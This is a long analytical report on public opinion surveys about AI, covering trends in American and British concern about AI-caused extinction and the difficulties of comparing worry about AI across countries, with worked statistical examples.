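In the longest American series, concern about extinction fell after 2023 and then rose again. YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race":

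| Survey date | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| June 2025 | 43% |

The first figure comes from a survey of 20,810 people. YouGov got the same total a few days later from a separate sample of 1,000, even though it had changed the earlier questions to avoid priming people to think badly of AI. The November 2023 figure combines the 18% who were very concerned with the 25% who were somewhat concerned (YouGov, 2023). MarketingProfs, a marketing trade publication, reported the low point of 36% in late 2024, from a survey of 1,110 people.

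The 10-point fall between April 2023 and late 2024 is too large to put down to chance. The 6-point rise in 2025 is less certain. YouGov gives a margin of error of about 4 points for the June survey. If both surveys had that margin, the rise barely exceeds the margin of error for the change, which is itself only a rough guide because the panel is opt-in.

During the same period, the share of Americans who told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life hardly changed. A poll about AI in daily life can therefore fail to detect a substantial drop, and presumably a substantial rise, in worry about extinction.

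Concern about AI ending humanity has risen among liberals but not conservatives. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023. The latest figures, from September 2026, were 61% and 44%. The national share is probably higher now than in 2023, unless concern fell sharply among moderates.

The political gap may have opened before the September warnings. In March 2026, YouGov asked about "a technology" ending the human race, without naming AI, and 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned. The figure for all Americans was 41%, but the wording is too different for it to be another point in the series.

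Quinnipiac's 73% doesn't belong in the series either. Much of the gap between it and YouGov's 43% from June 2025 probably comes from the wording of the questions. Quinnipiac asked whether AI "could" threaten humanity, while YouGov asked whether it "will" end it. Comparing the two figures would probably exaggerate any rise in worry over the fifteen months between them. A British poll supports this explanation. In December 2025, well before the September warnings, YouGov found 75% of Britons concerned that AI could eventually pose a threat to humanity, including 29% who were very concerned. That is close to Quinnipiac's figure, though from a different country.

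Britain has the longest record for the ranking question. In 2016, 5% of Britons put robots or AI among the three most likely causes of human extinction. The share was 7% in February 2022 and 17% in 2023. AI was the only threat on YouGov's list whose share rose over the last fifteen months of that period. But only about one in ten Britons expected an extinction event in their own lifetime, no higher a share than a year earlier.

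However, the share who wanted the government to have realistic plans for threats from robots and AI rose from 27% in 2016 to 64% in 2023. In September 2026, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported growing worry, but about AI's impact in general.

The American figure of 16% from August 2025 comes from the same ranking question and is close to the British 17% of two years earlier. The shares for nuclear war are identical. Because the figures come from different countries, they can't show a trend, but they suggest that AI's place behind nuclear war, climate change and pandemics isn't unique to one country.

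In April 2023, Rethink Priorities asked Americans about the risk of extinction within 10 and within 50 years, but since then it has tracked how much they worry about AI's impact on their lives and on society. This more general worry grew after 2023 and then nearly levelled off while YouGov's extinction figure was falling. A randomly chosen American in early 2025 had a 57% to 59% chance of being more worried than one chosen at random from its two 2023 surveys, and a 51% chance of being more worried than one from the summer of 2024, where 50% would mean no change. Agreement that AI poses significant danger also stayed essentially the same between 2024 and 2025.

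Rethink Priorities' results also show that people can agree a risk deserves attention without worrying about it. In June 2023 it asked Americans about a public statement, signed by leading AI scientists, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and 59% agreed. From the same survey, Elsey and Moss estimated that most adults did not actively worry about AI's negative effects. Only about 23% of those who rejected the statement gave as a reason that AI would not cause extinction, while many argued that other threats were more imminent.

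The Sentience Institute, which studies how people regard AI minds, runs another repeated American survey, the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. The institute added questions on current developments in AI in 2023 and ran another wave in 2025. *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) reports that Americans attributed more of a mind to AI in 2023 than in 2021 and had more moral concern for its welfare, but it gives no trend for worry about extinction.

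### Outside the United States and Britain

Evidence from other countries is limited. Ready Research's *AI Public Opinion Polling*, a database of 1,785 survey questions from 50 countries, contains 13 questions about extinction or catastrophe, asked in 10 countries. On average, 49% of people gave an answer that expressed concern. For its 12 questions about superintelligence and loss of control, also from 10 countries, the average was 62%.

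These averages suggest that such worries extend beyond the English-speaking world. They can't show which countries worry most, because they combine different questions and the database's summary does not break them down by country. Three organisations produced all the questions in each group, so the results also depend on how a few pollsters asked them. Dreksler and colleagues describe the Global South as "starkly underrepresented" in surveys about AI generally, and questions about extinction are rarer still.

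The most important gap in the evidence is China, one of the two countries that lead in AI. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025, including 2,036 in China. They showed people pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI and asked which they preferred. In six of the countries, people preferred proposals that put safety ahead of innovation. Chinese respondents leaned the same way, but the effect was weak enough that it could be due to chance, even though support for regulating AI in general was among the highest in China.

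No sound national survey seems to have asked people in China how likely they think human extinction from AI is, or how much it concerns them. Their responses to these proposals don't show that they are unafraid of it, because the proposals dealt with AI in workplaces, policing and warfare, and someone can favour innovation in all of these while fearing what a future system might do. Strong Chinese support for regulation is also hard to interpret, since it could reflect worries about fraud or jobs rather than extinction.

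## Which countries worry most, and how far the figures compare

In international surveys, the United States, Canada and Australia usually rank among the countries most worried about AI, and Japan and Israel among the least worried. The rankings of many other countries vary with the pollster and the question.

The table below shows the countries with the highest and lowest figures in four surveys. Ipsos's 2026 AI Monitor covered 23,532 adults in 32 countries, and Pew's 2025 survey covered 25 countries. Pew surveyed more than 50,000 people in 37 countries between February and June 2026, according to The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026). The last row uses International Social Survey Programme (ISSP) data from 29 countries, which Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro (2026) analysed in *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence*. The ISSP question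 was whether machines, computer programmes and AI will take over many human jobs within ten years.

| Survey | Answer counted as worried | High end | Middle | Low end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ipsos, 2026 | AI products make them nervous | Canada and Australia, 67% | Average 50% | Japan, 31%; Israel, 30% |
| Pew, 2025 | More concerned than excited | US and Italy, 50% | Median 34% | South Korea, 16% |
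| Pew, 2026 | More concerned than excited | Australia, 53% | Median 37% | Bangladesh, under 10% |
| ISSP, 2024 round | Very or somewhat worried about jobs | Philippines, 82% | Average 60% | Finland, 43% |

The rows can't be compared because the questions differ. Even the two Pew medians aren't directly comparable, since Pew added countries between the surveys. Rankings also depend on which countries each survey covered. Pew's 2025 survey did not include Finland or the Philippines, the two extremes in the ISSP data.

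In Pew Research Center's 2025 results, 13 of the 25 countries are clustered in the middle, between 29% and 39%. Outside the United States, Pew interviewed about 1,180 people per country on average, so the margin of error for the difference between two countries is roughly 4 points, and somewhat more after weighting. Chance alone could explain why France (35%) ranks five places above Sweden (31%). Bautista and colleagues give a similar warning about the middle of the ISSP ranking.

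### Countries that change places

South Korea is the most striking example of how a country's rank depends on the question asked. It had the smallest share of people who were mainly concerned about AI in Pew's 2025 survey, yet in 2026 it tied with Australia for first place in expecting AI to lead to job losses.

India's position changes almost as much between surveys. Ipsos found 63% of Indians nervous about AI products, one point more than in Britain. In Pew's 2025 survey, however, only 19% of Indians were more concerned than excited, the second-lowest share of any country surveyed. GlobeScan's *Global Divide in AI Sentiment* (2026) found that 40% of Generation Z, the youngest adults, expressed strong concern about the dangers of AI in both India and the United States.

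An academic study also found relatively high fear of AI in India. Dong, Bonnefon and three co-authors asked people in 20 countries about AI taking on particular roles, such as doctor or judge. According to the German science news service idw, fear was higher in India, Saudi Arabia and the United States than in Japan, China and Turkey.

The two conflicting results from the Philippines are both about jobs. The 82% in the ISSP data is the highest share in any of the 29 countries. But when Pew asked in 2026 whether AI would lead to more or fewer jobs over the next 20 years, more Filipinos chose "not sure" than "fewer jobs", according to TechSpot, so fewer than half can have chosen "fewer jobs". Some of the difference must come from the wording. The ISSP question asks how worried people are about a possible event, so someone with no idea whether it will happen can still answer "very worried".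 Pew's question asks for a prediction and lets people answer "not sure".

Whether Germany or Brazil appears more worried about AI depends on whether a poll asks about people's feelings or about AI's effect on society. In 2025, 29% of Germans and 48% of Brazilians told Pew they were more concerned than excited. But in the Public First poll that GZERO Media reported, Germany was among the five most negative countries about AI's effect on society, while Brazil was among the four most positive.

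The United States ranks much more consistently across surveys. It was at or near the top for concern in Pew's, Public First's and GlobeScan's results, and 68% of Americans were worried about jobs in the ISSP data, eight points above the average. But Americans' discomfort with an operation performed by a robot was close to the international average.

### Do English-speaking countries worry and Asian countries not?

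Ipsos has described a regional pattern for several years. Ipsos (2024) reported that excitement was highest in Asia and that Europe and the "Anglosphere" (countries such as the United States, Canada, Australia and Britain) were the most sceptical. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* again describes these four countries as more nervous and less excited than others. These findings are relative, so they don't show that English-speaking countries worry and Asian countries don't.

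Pew's 2025 results, sorted by region, allow a test with a different question and better samples:

| Region | Share more concerned than excited |
|---|---|
| Rich English-speaking countries | US 50%, Australia 49%, Canada 45%, UK 39% |
| Continental Europe | Italy 50%, Greece 47%, Spain 39%, Poland 37%, France 35%, Netherlands 34%, Hungary 33%, Sweden 31%, Germany 29% |
| Latin America | Brazil 48%, Argentina 39%, Mexico 35% |
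| Sub-Saharan Africa | Kenya 31%, South Africa 30%, Nigeria 24% |
| South and East Asia | Indonesia 32%, Japan 28%, India 19%, South Korea 16% |
| Middle East | Turkey 26%, Israel 21% |

Concern in all four rich English-speaking countries is above the median and higher than in any Asian country in the survey. Kenya, South Africa and Nigeria, where English is also an official language, are all below the median. Concern is also high outside the English-speaking world, with Italy, Greece and Brazil level with the United States or close to it.

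*Europeans Are More Pragmatic About AI Than Their Prophets* (Dessewffy, 2026) reports a sharper divide between English speakers and continental Europeans in another survey, which covered nine countries. In it, 50% of Americans and 46% of Britons said AI already harms society, compared with 35% in continental Europe. But when asked about AI's merits, between 41% and 45% of people in Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary gave a neutral answer or didn't know, so the 35% figure doesn't mean that the rest approve of AI. A single European average also hides differences between countries, such as the 21-point gap between Italy and Germany in Pew's data.

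The claim about Asia is weaker, because few people in Pew's Asian countries were mainly concerned but few were mainly excited either: 22% in South Korea, 16% in Japan and India, and 14% in Indonesia, against a median of 16% for all 25 countries. In South Korea 61% chose "equally concerned and excited", the highest share in the survey, and in Japan 55% did. If we add this group to those who were mainly concerned, 77% of South Koreans were at least as concerned as excited, compared with 88% of Americans. The gap between the two countries is then 11 points, down from 34 when only the mainly concerned are counted.

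Asia also contains both ends of the range in the ISSP data. Bautista and colleagues looked at jobs, driverless cars and robotic surgery, and found the Philippines the most worried or uncomfortable country on all three. Japanese and South Korean respondents were consistently more comfortable than others with the cars and the surgery. In GlobeScan's results for Generation Z, strong concern was almost as common in Indonesia (39%) as in the United States, but it was below 20% in some other Asian countries.

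The evidence suggests only that people in rich English-speaking countries are more likely than most to say that AI worries them more than it excites them, and that people in Japan and South Korea are less likely to say so. This is weak evidence about Asia as a whole, and it does not mean that Japanese or South Korean people are untroubled by AI.

### Who answers, and who doesn't

Some of these differences between countries may reflect who was surveyed more than what people think. Ipsos relies mainly on online volunteers, who are close to representative of the public in Canada but in India come from the minority who are online. Pew interviewed Indians face to face, so the two organisations surveyed partly different groups there.

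It is unclear whether Ipsos's online samples overstate or understate worry. Heavy internet users tend to be more positive about AI, which suggests that online samples understate it, but people who are rarely online may have no view of AI. In India and Kenya, fewer than half of the people Pew interviewed in 2025 had heard or read even a little about AI.

Pew has better samples, but many people in some countries don't answer its question. In India, the three published answers add up to only 74%, so about a quarter of the people interviewed there gave none of them. The share was about a fifth in Nigeria and Turkey, and 16% in Israel. It was never more than 6% in the 13 countries, all fairly rich, where Pew interviewed by telephone. Pew calculates its percentages from everyone interviewed, so the missing answers lower the figures for concern in India, Nigeria and Turkey.

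Counting only those who answered raises India's share of mainly concerned people from 19% to 26% and Nigeria's from 24% to 30%, while South Korea's stays at 16%. India is still near the bottom, but most of its gap with Japan, at 28%, disappears. This assumes that the people left out would have answered as the others did, which is doubtful if they had never heard of AI.

### Translation

Asking people in different countries whether AI makes them "nervous" requires translating the word, and near-equivalents can differ in strength. The Spanish-language version of the report (Ipsos, 2026) uses the verb phrase "me ponen" in its statement about AI products. This phrase is normally completed with *nervioso*, which can mean restless or irritable as well as apprehensive. *45% of Japanese Respondents Say AI Has Significantly Changed Their Daily Lives* (PR Times, 2026), an English version of an Ipsos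 press release, reports that 31% of respondents in Japan feel "anxious", the same figure that Ipsos reports elsewhere for "nervous".

Neither example proves that the questionnaires differed in meaning, since a translator may have chosen a different word only for the report or the press release. But anxiety is usually stronger than nervousness. If the Japanese question asked about anxiety, fewer people would agree with it, and the survey would understate how nervous people in Japan are.

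The ISSP tries to limit this problem by having researchers from several countries write the questions together, which makes it less likely that a question makes sense in only one culture. The drafting group for the 2024 round came from Austria, France, the Philippines, South Africa and South Korea. National teams still have to translate the common questionnaire, and "somewhat worried" has no exact counterpart in many languages.

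### Agreeing with everything

Acquiescence, or agreeing with any statement, affects Ipsos's comparison more than the others, because Ipsos asks people to agree or disagree. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that 30% of respondents in India would agree with any statement. To get the observed 63% nervous, only 47% of the remaining respondents would need to be nervous:

(63% − 30%) / 70% = 47%

That would move these Indians from well above the 32-country average to slightly below it. Nobody knows the true share of such respondents in India, and other countries have them too.

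Subtracting the share who are nervous from the share who are excited roughly corrects for people who agree with everything, because they count once in each share and cancel out. In India, 79% were excited and 63% nervous, a difference of +16 points. In Japan, PR Times reports 47% excited and 31% nervous or anxious, which is also +16. For Britain the difference is −33. India and Japan are therefore level on this measure despite being 32 points apart on nervousness, and Britain is far below both.

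This agrees fairly well with Pew, which found that relatively few people in India or Japan were mainly concerned. But subtraction also removes people who really are both nervous and excited, so it can't show whether Indians have stronger mixed feelings than the Japanese or are just more likely to agree with survey statements.

Acquiescence, a habit of saying yes or choosing high numbers, can't explain why Filipinos were the most concerned on all three ISSP questions. The question about jobs runs from "very worried" to "not at all worried", while the questions about cars and surgery use a scale from 0 to 10 on which high numbers mean comfort. Filipinos therefore had to pick the worried end of the first scale and low numbers on the other two. A habit of choosing the ends of scales could have contributed to the result, so the exact figure of 82% is less certain than the country's place near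 the top.

### Surveys at different times

Opinion about AI can change quickly. In Pew's American surveys, concern rose by 14 points in the eight months to August 2023. If concern had risen identically in two countries, but a pollster had interviewed one before the rise and the other after it, the second would have appeared 14 points more worried.

Ipsos is the most careful to survey countries at the same time. According to Stanford HAI, it carried out its whole 2025 survey between 21 March and 4 April. Pew took longer that year, asking the question in 24 countries between January and April and in the United States in June. A gap of a few months probably matters little in an uneventful year.

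The ISSP data are the weakest here. Bautista and colleagues give interview dates from late 2022, around the release of ChatGPT, to early 2026, when hundreds of millions of people were using such tools. The start date is puzzling because the drafting group did not finish the questionnaire until 25 August 2023. Perhaps one country's file contains a wrong date. Even without that country, the interviews could be more than two years apart, so some of the difference between countries may be change over time.

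### Whether a question measures the same thing everywhere

Researchers call the underlying requirement measurement invariance. A question has it if people with the same level of worry tend to give the same answer in every country. A simple model shows what can go wrong:

answer = starting point + strength × actual worry + chance

To compare national averages, researchers need a survey question to have the same starting point and the same strength in each country. The starting point is the answer that people with no particular worry tend to give, and the strength is how far the answer moves when actual worry increases. Translation, politeness and habits of using scales can change either one.

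If only the strength of the link between people's answers and their underlying concern is the same across countries, researchers can still compare groups within a country. If respondents in one country always answer a point higher than their feelings warrant, its national average will be too high, but the gap between its old and young people will be correct. So a finding such as Pew's in 2025, that older adults are more concerned than younger ones in 18 of 25 countries, is safer than a ranking of the 25 countries.

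Testing for invariance requires several questions about the same feeling, so that researchers can check whether the answers fit together in the same way in each country. If people in two countries answer four questions about worry alike, but one country scores much higher on a fifth, there is probably something wrong with the fifth question or its translation. Ipsos's ranking by nervousness and Pew's ranking by concern each rest on a single question, which can't be tested this way on its own.

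The three ISSP questions don't form a natural set for this purpose either. Bautista and colleagues argue that people judge each use of AI separately, so a country can worry about jobs and be relaxed about robotic surgery even if the questions are sound. Without a proper test, the best evidence is agreement between surveys with different weaknesses. For example, Diego-Rosell's results from the Gallup World Poll also show high worry in Western countries, although Gallup asked about each feeling separately. Pew, Ipsos and Gallup are unlikely to have all exaggerated Western worry for the same reason. There is no such agreement about India, so its place in any one ranking deserves little trust.

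### What it means that 5–7% of the variation is between countries

Bautista and colleagues also found that differences between countries accounted for only about 5% to 7% of the variation in attitudes, while differences between people in the same country accounted for the rest. Gaps between countries can still be large. Worry about jobs, for example, is 39 points higher in the Philippines than in Finland.

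The statistic is called the intraclass correlation. It is the share of all variation in answers that lies between countries and not between people within them. Because the researchers reduced each answer to worried or not worried, they used a logistic model. In this model each person has a hidden level of worry, made up of a national level plus a personal deviation from it, and says "worried" if the total passes a threshold. The personal deviations have a fixed variance of π²/3, or about 3.29, which is a property of the logistic curve. If v is the variance of the national levels, then

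intraclass correlation = v / (v + 3.29)

With a correlation of 6%, the middle of the reported range, this gives

v = 0.06 × 3.29 / 0.94 = 0.21

The standard deviation, a measure of how far a typical country is from the average, is the square root of v, or 0.458. This is in log-odds, the scale on which the model works. The log-odds of a share p are the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), so a share of 60% has log-odds of 0.405. Moving one standard deviation up or down from there and converting back to percentages gives:

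- one standard deviation above: 0.405 + 0.458 = 0.863, or about 70% worried
- one standard deviation below: 0.405 − 0.458 = −0.053, or about 49% worried

Two ordinary countries can therefore be 21 points apart even though only 6% of the variation is between countries. If that share were 5%, their figures would be about 50% and 69%, and if it were 7%, about 48% and 71%. At 6%, countries two standard deviations below and above the average would be at about 38% and 79%. The actual extremes, 43% in Finland and 82% in the Philippines, are roughly what one would expect among 29 countries.

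Differences between countries account for a small share of the variation because people in the same country disagree so much. If 40% of people were worried in half of all countries and 80% in the other half, the overall average would be 60%. With each answer coded as 1 for worried and 0 for not worried, the total variance would be 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, and the variance between countries would be 0.2² = 0.04. Even with a 40-point gap, only a sixth of the variation would be between countries.

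In Pew's data, age groups within one country can differ more than whole countries do. In Israel in 2025, 46% of adults under 35 were more excited than concerned about AI, compared with 15% of those aged 50 and over. This 31-point gap is larger than the 20-point gap between the most and least excited of the 25 countries, Israel (29%) and Canada (9%).

A small intraclass correlation means that nationality is a poor guide to what an individual thinks. The Philippines and Finland are at opposite ends of the ranking, but if you pick one person at random from each, there is only a 47% chance, based on the ISSP percentages, that the Filipino is worried about jobs and the Finn isn't. There is an 8% chance of the reverse, and a 45% chance that both are worried or neither is.

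Measurement errors also affect how well the 5–7% reflects national differences in opinion. Careless and random answers add to the variation within countries, which makes the share between countries look smaller. Differences in translation, interview method and date usually make it look larger. The figure alone doesn't show how far these errors cancel out.

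## Why concern differs between countries

In 2026, Canadians were more than twice as likely as Israelis to tell Ipsos that AI products made them nervous. Pollsters and academics have attributed such gaps to national income, trust in government, hopes for the economy, awareness of AI, general optimism about technology, and how much a society wants to keep things as they are. These explanations are hard to separate because rich countries also tend to be more democratic, older and better educated, and because even the largest surveys discussed here cover fewer than 50 countries.

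### National income

People in poorer countries may have more to gain from AI and less to lose. Economics Observatory, a British website where economists explain research to the public, compared Ipsos survey results with GDP per person, adjusted for local prices. People in every country below about $36,000, roughly the level of Malaysia or Chile, expected more benefits than drawbacks from AI. The most cautious countries were rich ones, such as the United States, Norway and the Netherlands. Singapore was the exception, a rich country that was strongly optimistic.

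Surveys about trust show a similar pattern. In a United Nations survey of 21 countries, more than six in ten people in developing nations believed that AI systems serve society's best interests, according to *Study* (2025), an article in the Malaysian newspaper The Star. *Ipsos Global Survey* (Hampson, Samson and Simpson, 2025) covers 16 countries and reports that three-quarters of people in the Middle East and Africa trusted AI, compared with less than a third in North America and Western Europe.

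But people can trust AI or expect benefits from it and still worry about it. Unrepresentative online samples in poor countries may also exaggerate this pattern, but they can't fully explain it. Pew, which uses better samples, found that people in high-income countries were more likely than those in middle-income countries to expect job losses from AI (Southern, 2026, *More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds*).

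In Pew's 2025 survey of 25 countries, concern about AI was only slightly higher in high-income countries than in middle-income ones. The median share of people who were more concerned than excited was 36% across the 16 high-income countries and 31% across the nine middle-income countries. Among the high-income countries, the share ranged from 16% to 50%, so income leaves most of the differences between rich countries unexplained. The pattern reverses in continental Europe, where the three richest of the nine countries surveyed (the Netherlands, Sweden and Germany) were less concerned than Italy, Greece, Spain, Poland and France.

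South Korea (16%), Israel (21%) and Japan (28%) were the least concerned of the 16 high-income countries. Israel and Japan also had the lowest shares of people nervous about AI in Ipsos's 2026 survey, so the wording of Pew's question doesn't explain their low concern. Some poorer countries are exceptions too. Brazil, at 48%, was almost level with the United States. In GlobeScan's results for Generation Z, strong concern about AI's dangers was as common in Kenya as in Australia (both 34%) and more common in South Africa (39%).

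Economics Observatory also describes a study of 14,000 workers in 31 countries, which found that those in more developed countries were less optimistic about AI's economic impact. The study suggests three reasons. Poorer countries may see AI as a way to modernise and make up for missing skills. Workers in richer countries may know more about the risks. And generative AI automates service tasks, which are a larger share of the work in rich economies.

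The last reason should apply to South Korea, where expectations of job losses are among the highest anywhere. Yet few South Koreans are mainly concerned about AI overall, so national income may explain worry about jobs better than it explains overall feelings about AI. Another possible explanation is that ageing countries welcome machines because they are short of workers. That would fit Japan and South Korea but not Italy, which is also ageing fast and was as concerned as the United States.

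### Trust in government, and democracy

People might worry less about AI if they expect their government to keep it under control. *'Anglosphere' most nervous about rise of AI, global survey finds* (Booth, 2025) reports that the differences between countries in Ipsos's 30-country survey appeared to correlate with trust in governments to regulate AI. Stanford HAI likewise reports that Southeast Asian countries are the most optimistic about AI and the most trusting of their own governments to regulate it.

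Pew Research Center asked about trust and concern in 2025. Five of the countries it singled out show the pattern:

| Country | Trust their country to regulate AI | More concerned than excited |
|---|---|---|
| India | 89% | 19% |
| Indonesia | 74% | 32% |
| Israel | 72% | 21% |
| United States | 44% | 50% |
| Greece | 22% | 47% |

Trust could help explain Israel's level of concern, which income cannot. But Pew picked several of these countries because their trust figures were unusually high or low, so the pattern is probably less consistent across all 25. Even among these countries, Americans were twice as trusting as Greeks but no less concerned.

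The trust question also probably does not measure views about AI regulation. Fewer than half of the Indians Pew interviewed had heard or read even a little about AI, so at least 39% of those interviewed must have trusted India to regulate AI despite having heard nothing about it or being unsure whether they had. They were presumably expressing general confidence in their government. Party loyalty also matters. In the United States, 54% of Republicans and people leaning Republican trusted the country to regulate AI, compared with 36% of Democrats and people leaning Democratic.

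Low concern about AI could also lead people to trust their country to regulate it. Pew found that people who are more enthusiastic about AI are generally more likely to have this trust, and some of them may have it because they see little that needs regulating.

Hampson and colleagues found that support for regulating AI was strongest in Africa and the Middle East, where views of its benefits were also the most positive. They suggest that people there embrace AI because they believe good governance will hold it to account. If trust in government were the only factor, regions that wanted more regulation might be expected to view AI less positively.

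A related explanation concerns the political system itself. Kiss and Rosa-García (2025), in *Democracy and AI Acceptance*, combined the Melbourne and KPMG survey of 47 countries with a democracy index that runs from 0 to 10. More democratic countries were less accepting of AI. Democracy alone accounted for 48.5% of the variation between countries in acceptance, and the correlation is the square root of that share, with a minus sign because the relationship is negative:

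correlation = −√0.485 = −0.70

The same calculation gives −0.77 for how trustworthy people think AI is and −0.69 for how much they trust it. These links are strong, but they involve acceptance and trust, not worry.

Kiss and Rosa-García suggest that people who are used to opaque decisions by those in authority may object less to opaque decisions by a machine. People in authoritarian countries may also hesitate to criticise a technology that their government promotes. However, the link between democracy and concern remained when the researchers left out China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Egypt. It also remained when they used democracy scores from 2017, before the AI boom, so AI's recent effects on politics are unlikely to have produced it. South Korea, Japan and Israel also fit this pattern poorly, because all three hold competitive elections but have low levels of concern.

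### Hopes for the economy

According to Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands*, people tend to be most excited about AI in the countries where they most expect it to help the economy, such as Thailand, Indonesia and Malaysia. Britons are less excited and expect less economic benefit. In 2026, only 18% told Ipsos that AI would improve the national economy over the next three to five years, and 14% thought it would improve the job market.

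Hampson and colleagues write that concern differs because people in emerging economies see AI as a way to get better access to healthcare, public services and banking, while people in advanced economies associate it with lost jobs, biased algorithms and disinformation.

Expecting AI to help the economy may be part of the same attitude as being excited about it, rather than an explanation for that excitement. Someone who likes AI will tend to express both opinions, without either causing the other. To show that economic hopes come first, researchers would need to follow the same people over time or change their expectations in an experiment.

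South Korea again doesn't fit this explanation, at least if people judge the economy by jobs. But a country can lose jobs and still get richer. South Koreans may expect their economy to do well because the country makes many of the memory chips that AI runs on, and a question about job losses doesn't measure that expectation.

What excites Indians about AI evidently doesn't stop them from worrying about it. Their high excitement fits the economic explanation, but in Ipsos's survey they were also about as nervous as Britons. Almost everyone Hampson and colleagues surveyed in India was worried about how their data is handled.

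India can count for or against nearly every explanation, depending on the survey question. It is a fairly poor country with very high trust in its government, so the income and trust explanations both predict little worry. The results of Pew's balance question fit that prediction, but those of Ipsos's question about nervousness don't. Subtracting nervousness from excitement doesn't support the income explanation either, because India and Japan come out level although Japan is several times richer per person. Researchers probably need to explain hope and worry separately, instead of placing countries on a single scale from one to the other.

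### Awareness and the ecological fallacy

People who know more about AI might worry more because they have heard about its dangers, or less because it is familiar. To find out which, it is tempting to check whether well-informed countries are more worried. But a link between national averages need not hold between individuals, and assuming that it does is called the ecological fallacy. Two invented countries show why:

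| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Share who are well informed | 80% | 20% |
| Worried, among the well informed | 50% | 20% |
| Worried, among everyone else | 60% | 30% |
| Worried, whole country | 52% | 28% |

People in Country A are better informed about AI than people in the other country, and more worried about it. Yet within each country, well-informed people are 10 points less worried than others. Something else, perhaps politics or the news media, makes people in Country A more worried, however much they know about AI.

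Pew Research Center found a strong correlation across 25 countries between GDP per person and awareness of AI. About half of adults in Japan, Germany, France and the United States had heard or read a lot about AI, compared with 14% in India and 12% in Kenya. Richer countries are also somewhat more worried about AI, but this doesn't establish that better-informed countries are more worried, because two things that each correlate with income need not correlate with each other. Concern averaged about 36% in the four well-informed countries and 25% in India and Kenya, but the first figure drops to 31% without the United States. Adults in Germany and Japan were less concerned than those in Kenya.

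The evidence about individuals is better. Pew Research Center's *Concern and excitement about AI* (2025) found that in many countries, people who had heard a lot about AI were more likely than others to be mainly excited about it. In South Korea, 39% of them were, compared with 19% of those who had heard a little. This doesn't necessarily mean they were less concerned, because fewer of them may have chosen the middle option, "equally concerned and excited". Data on internet use suggest that they may also be less concerned. People who are online almost constantly are more likely to have heard a lot about AI, and in Greece 20% of these constant users were mainly concerned, compared with 52% of people who go online less often.

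So well-informed people are probably less worried in many countries, but it is unclear whether well-informed countries are more worried.

Education is a better example of the fallacy. In about half of the countries Pew surveyed, people with less education were more likely to be mainly concerned about AI. But *WEIRD Institutions and Consumers Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence in 31 Countries* reports that people are less willing to trust AI in countries with higher levels of education. (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic.) Trust and concern are different measures, so this isn't an exact reversal. Still, it would probably be wrong to conclude from the national averages that schooling makes people wary of AI.

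The choice of measure also affects which countries count as well informed. Pew asked how much people had heard about AI, and richer countries scored higher. But Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* reports that people in emerging economies use AI more than those in advanced economies and rate their own AI training and knowledge higher. Part of this difference must come from the samples, since the Melbourne survey was online and Pew interviewed people face to face in most of the poorer countries. People in some countries may also rate their own skills more generously than people in others.

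AI use doesn't reliably predict a country's attitudes either. Economics Observatory cites Microsoft estimates that over 60% of people in Singapore use AI, compared with about 35% in Britain, which matches Singapore's greater optimism. But it also cites a survey in which 55% of American adults used AI tools, yet Americans are among the most worried people in the world.

### Optimism about technology

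Some people may expect AI to improve the world because they expect new technology in general to do so. In *Conditional Values*, Flanders and Nungsari (2026) tested this using responses from 40,960 people in 24 countries to the World Values Survey, a long-running academic study. Respondents said whether AI was good or bad for humanity, and whether science and technology were making the world better or worse.

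Flanders and Nungsari trained a statistical model to predict people's opinion of AI from 287 other pieces of information about them. People's opinion of science and technology was the strongest predictor. The researchers also built ten models for each country, each using a different subset of people. In 20 of the 24 countries, opinion of science and technology was among the ten best predictors in at least half of the country's models, and no other predictor was nearly as consistent.

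Optimism about science and technology does not explain why people in some countries view AI more favourably than people in others. The group made up of Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia and Morocco was the least optimistic about science and technology but had the most favourable view of AI. Among people there who gave an opinion, 65.7% called AI good for humanity. The figure was 61.0% in a group of ten more secular countries, including the United States, Japan and Sweden, where optimism about science was higher.

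The comparison somewhat overstates how positive the first group is, because the percentages exclude people who had never heard of AI, and there were more of them in that group. The link between the two opinions also differed. In the secular group, people who were one standard deviation more optimistic about science were about 14 percentage points more likely to call AI good. In Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia and Morocco, the estimated link was slightly negative, but too uncertain to distinguish from zero. When Flanders and Nungsari trained a model on the other countries and applied it to each of these four, its predictions were little better than chance.

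Reasoning from one level to the other also goes wrong here, this time from individuals to countries. Within most countries, optimism about technology distinguishes people who favour AI from those who don't, but it can't explain why people in these four countries are so favourable towards AI.

### Protecting the status quo or changing it

Ipsos argues that people's existing attitudes are driving their attitudes to AI. In particular, it has suggested that societies that want to protect the status quo are warier of AI than those that want to change it. On this view, people in comfortable countries see AI as a threat to what they have, while people in countries eager to develop see it as an opportunity. This fits the broad contrast in Ipsos's own results, in which people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI and people in Europe and North America were more nervous.

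This explanation makes almost the same predictions as the income explanation. To separate them, researchers would need to find rich countries that want change and poor countries that don't, using a measure of the desire for change that doesn't mention AI. Ipsos doesn't appear to have published such a measure for each country. Without one, researchers can too easily decide that a country wants change after seeing that it likes AI. Japan, for instance, is rich and politically stable, and few people would have picked it in advance as a society eager for upheaval.

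Some indirect evidence comes from Flanders and Nungsari, who sorted people into 11 groups by values and social position, without using their opinions of AI. If people attached to the existing order were generally wary of AI, the traditional groups should have been the most negative. One religious and socially traditional group was the least favourable, with 49.1% calling AI good for humanity. But 60.3% of another religious group, with even stricter views on personal morality, called it good, compared with 54.1% of the most secular and socially liberal group.

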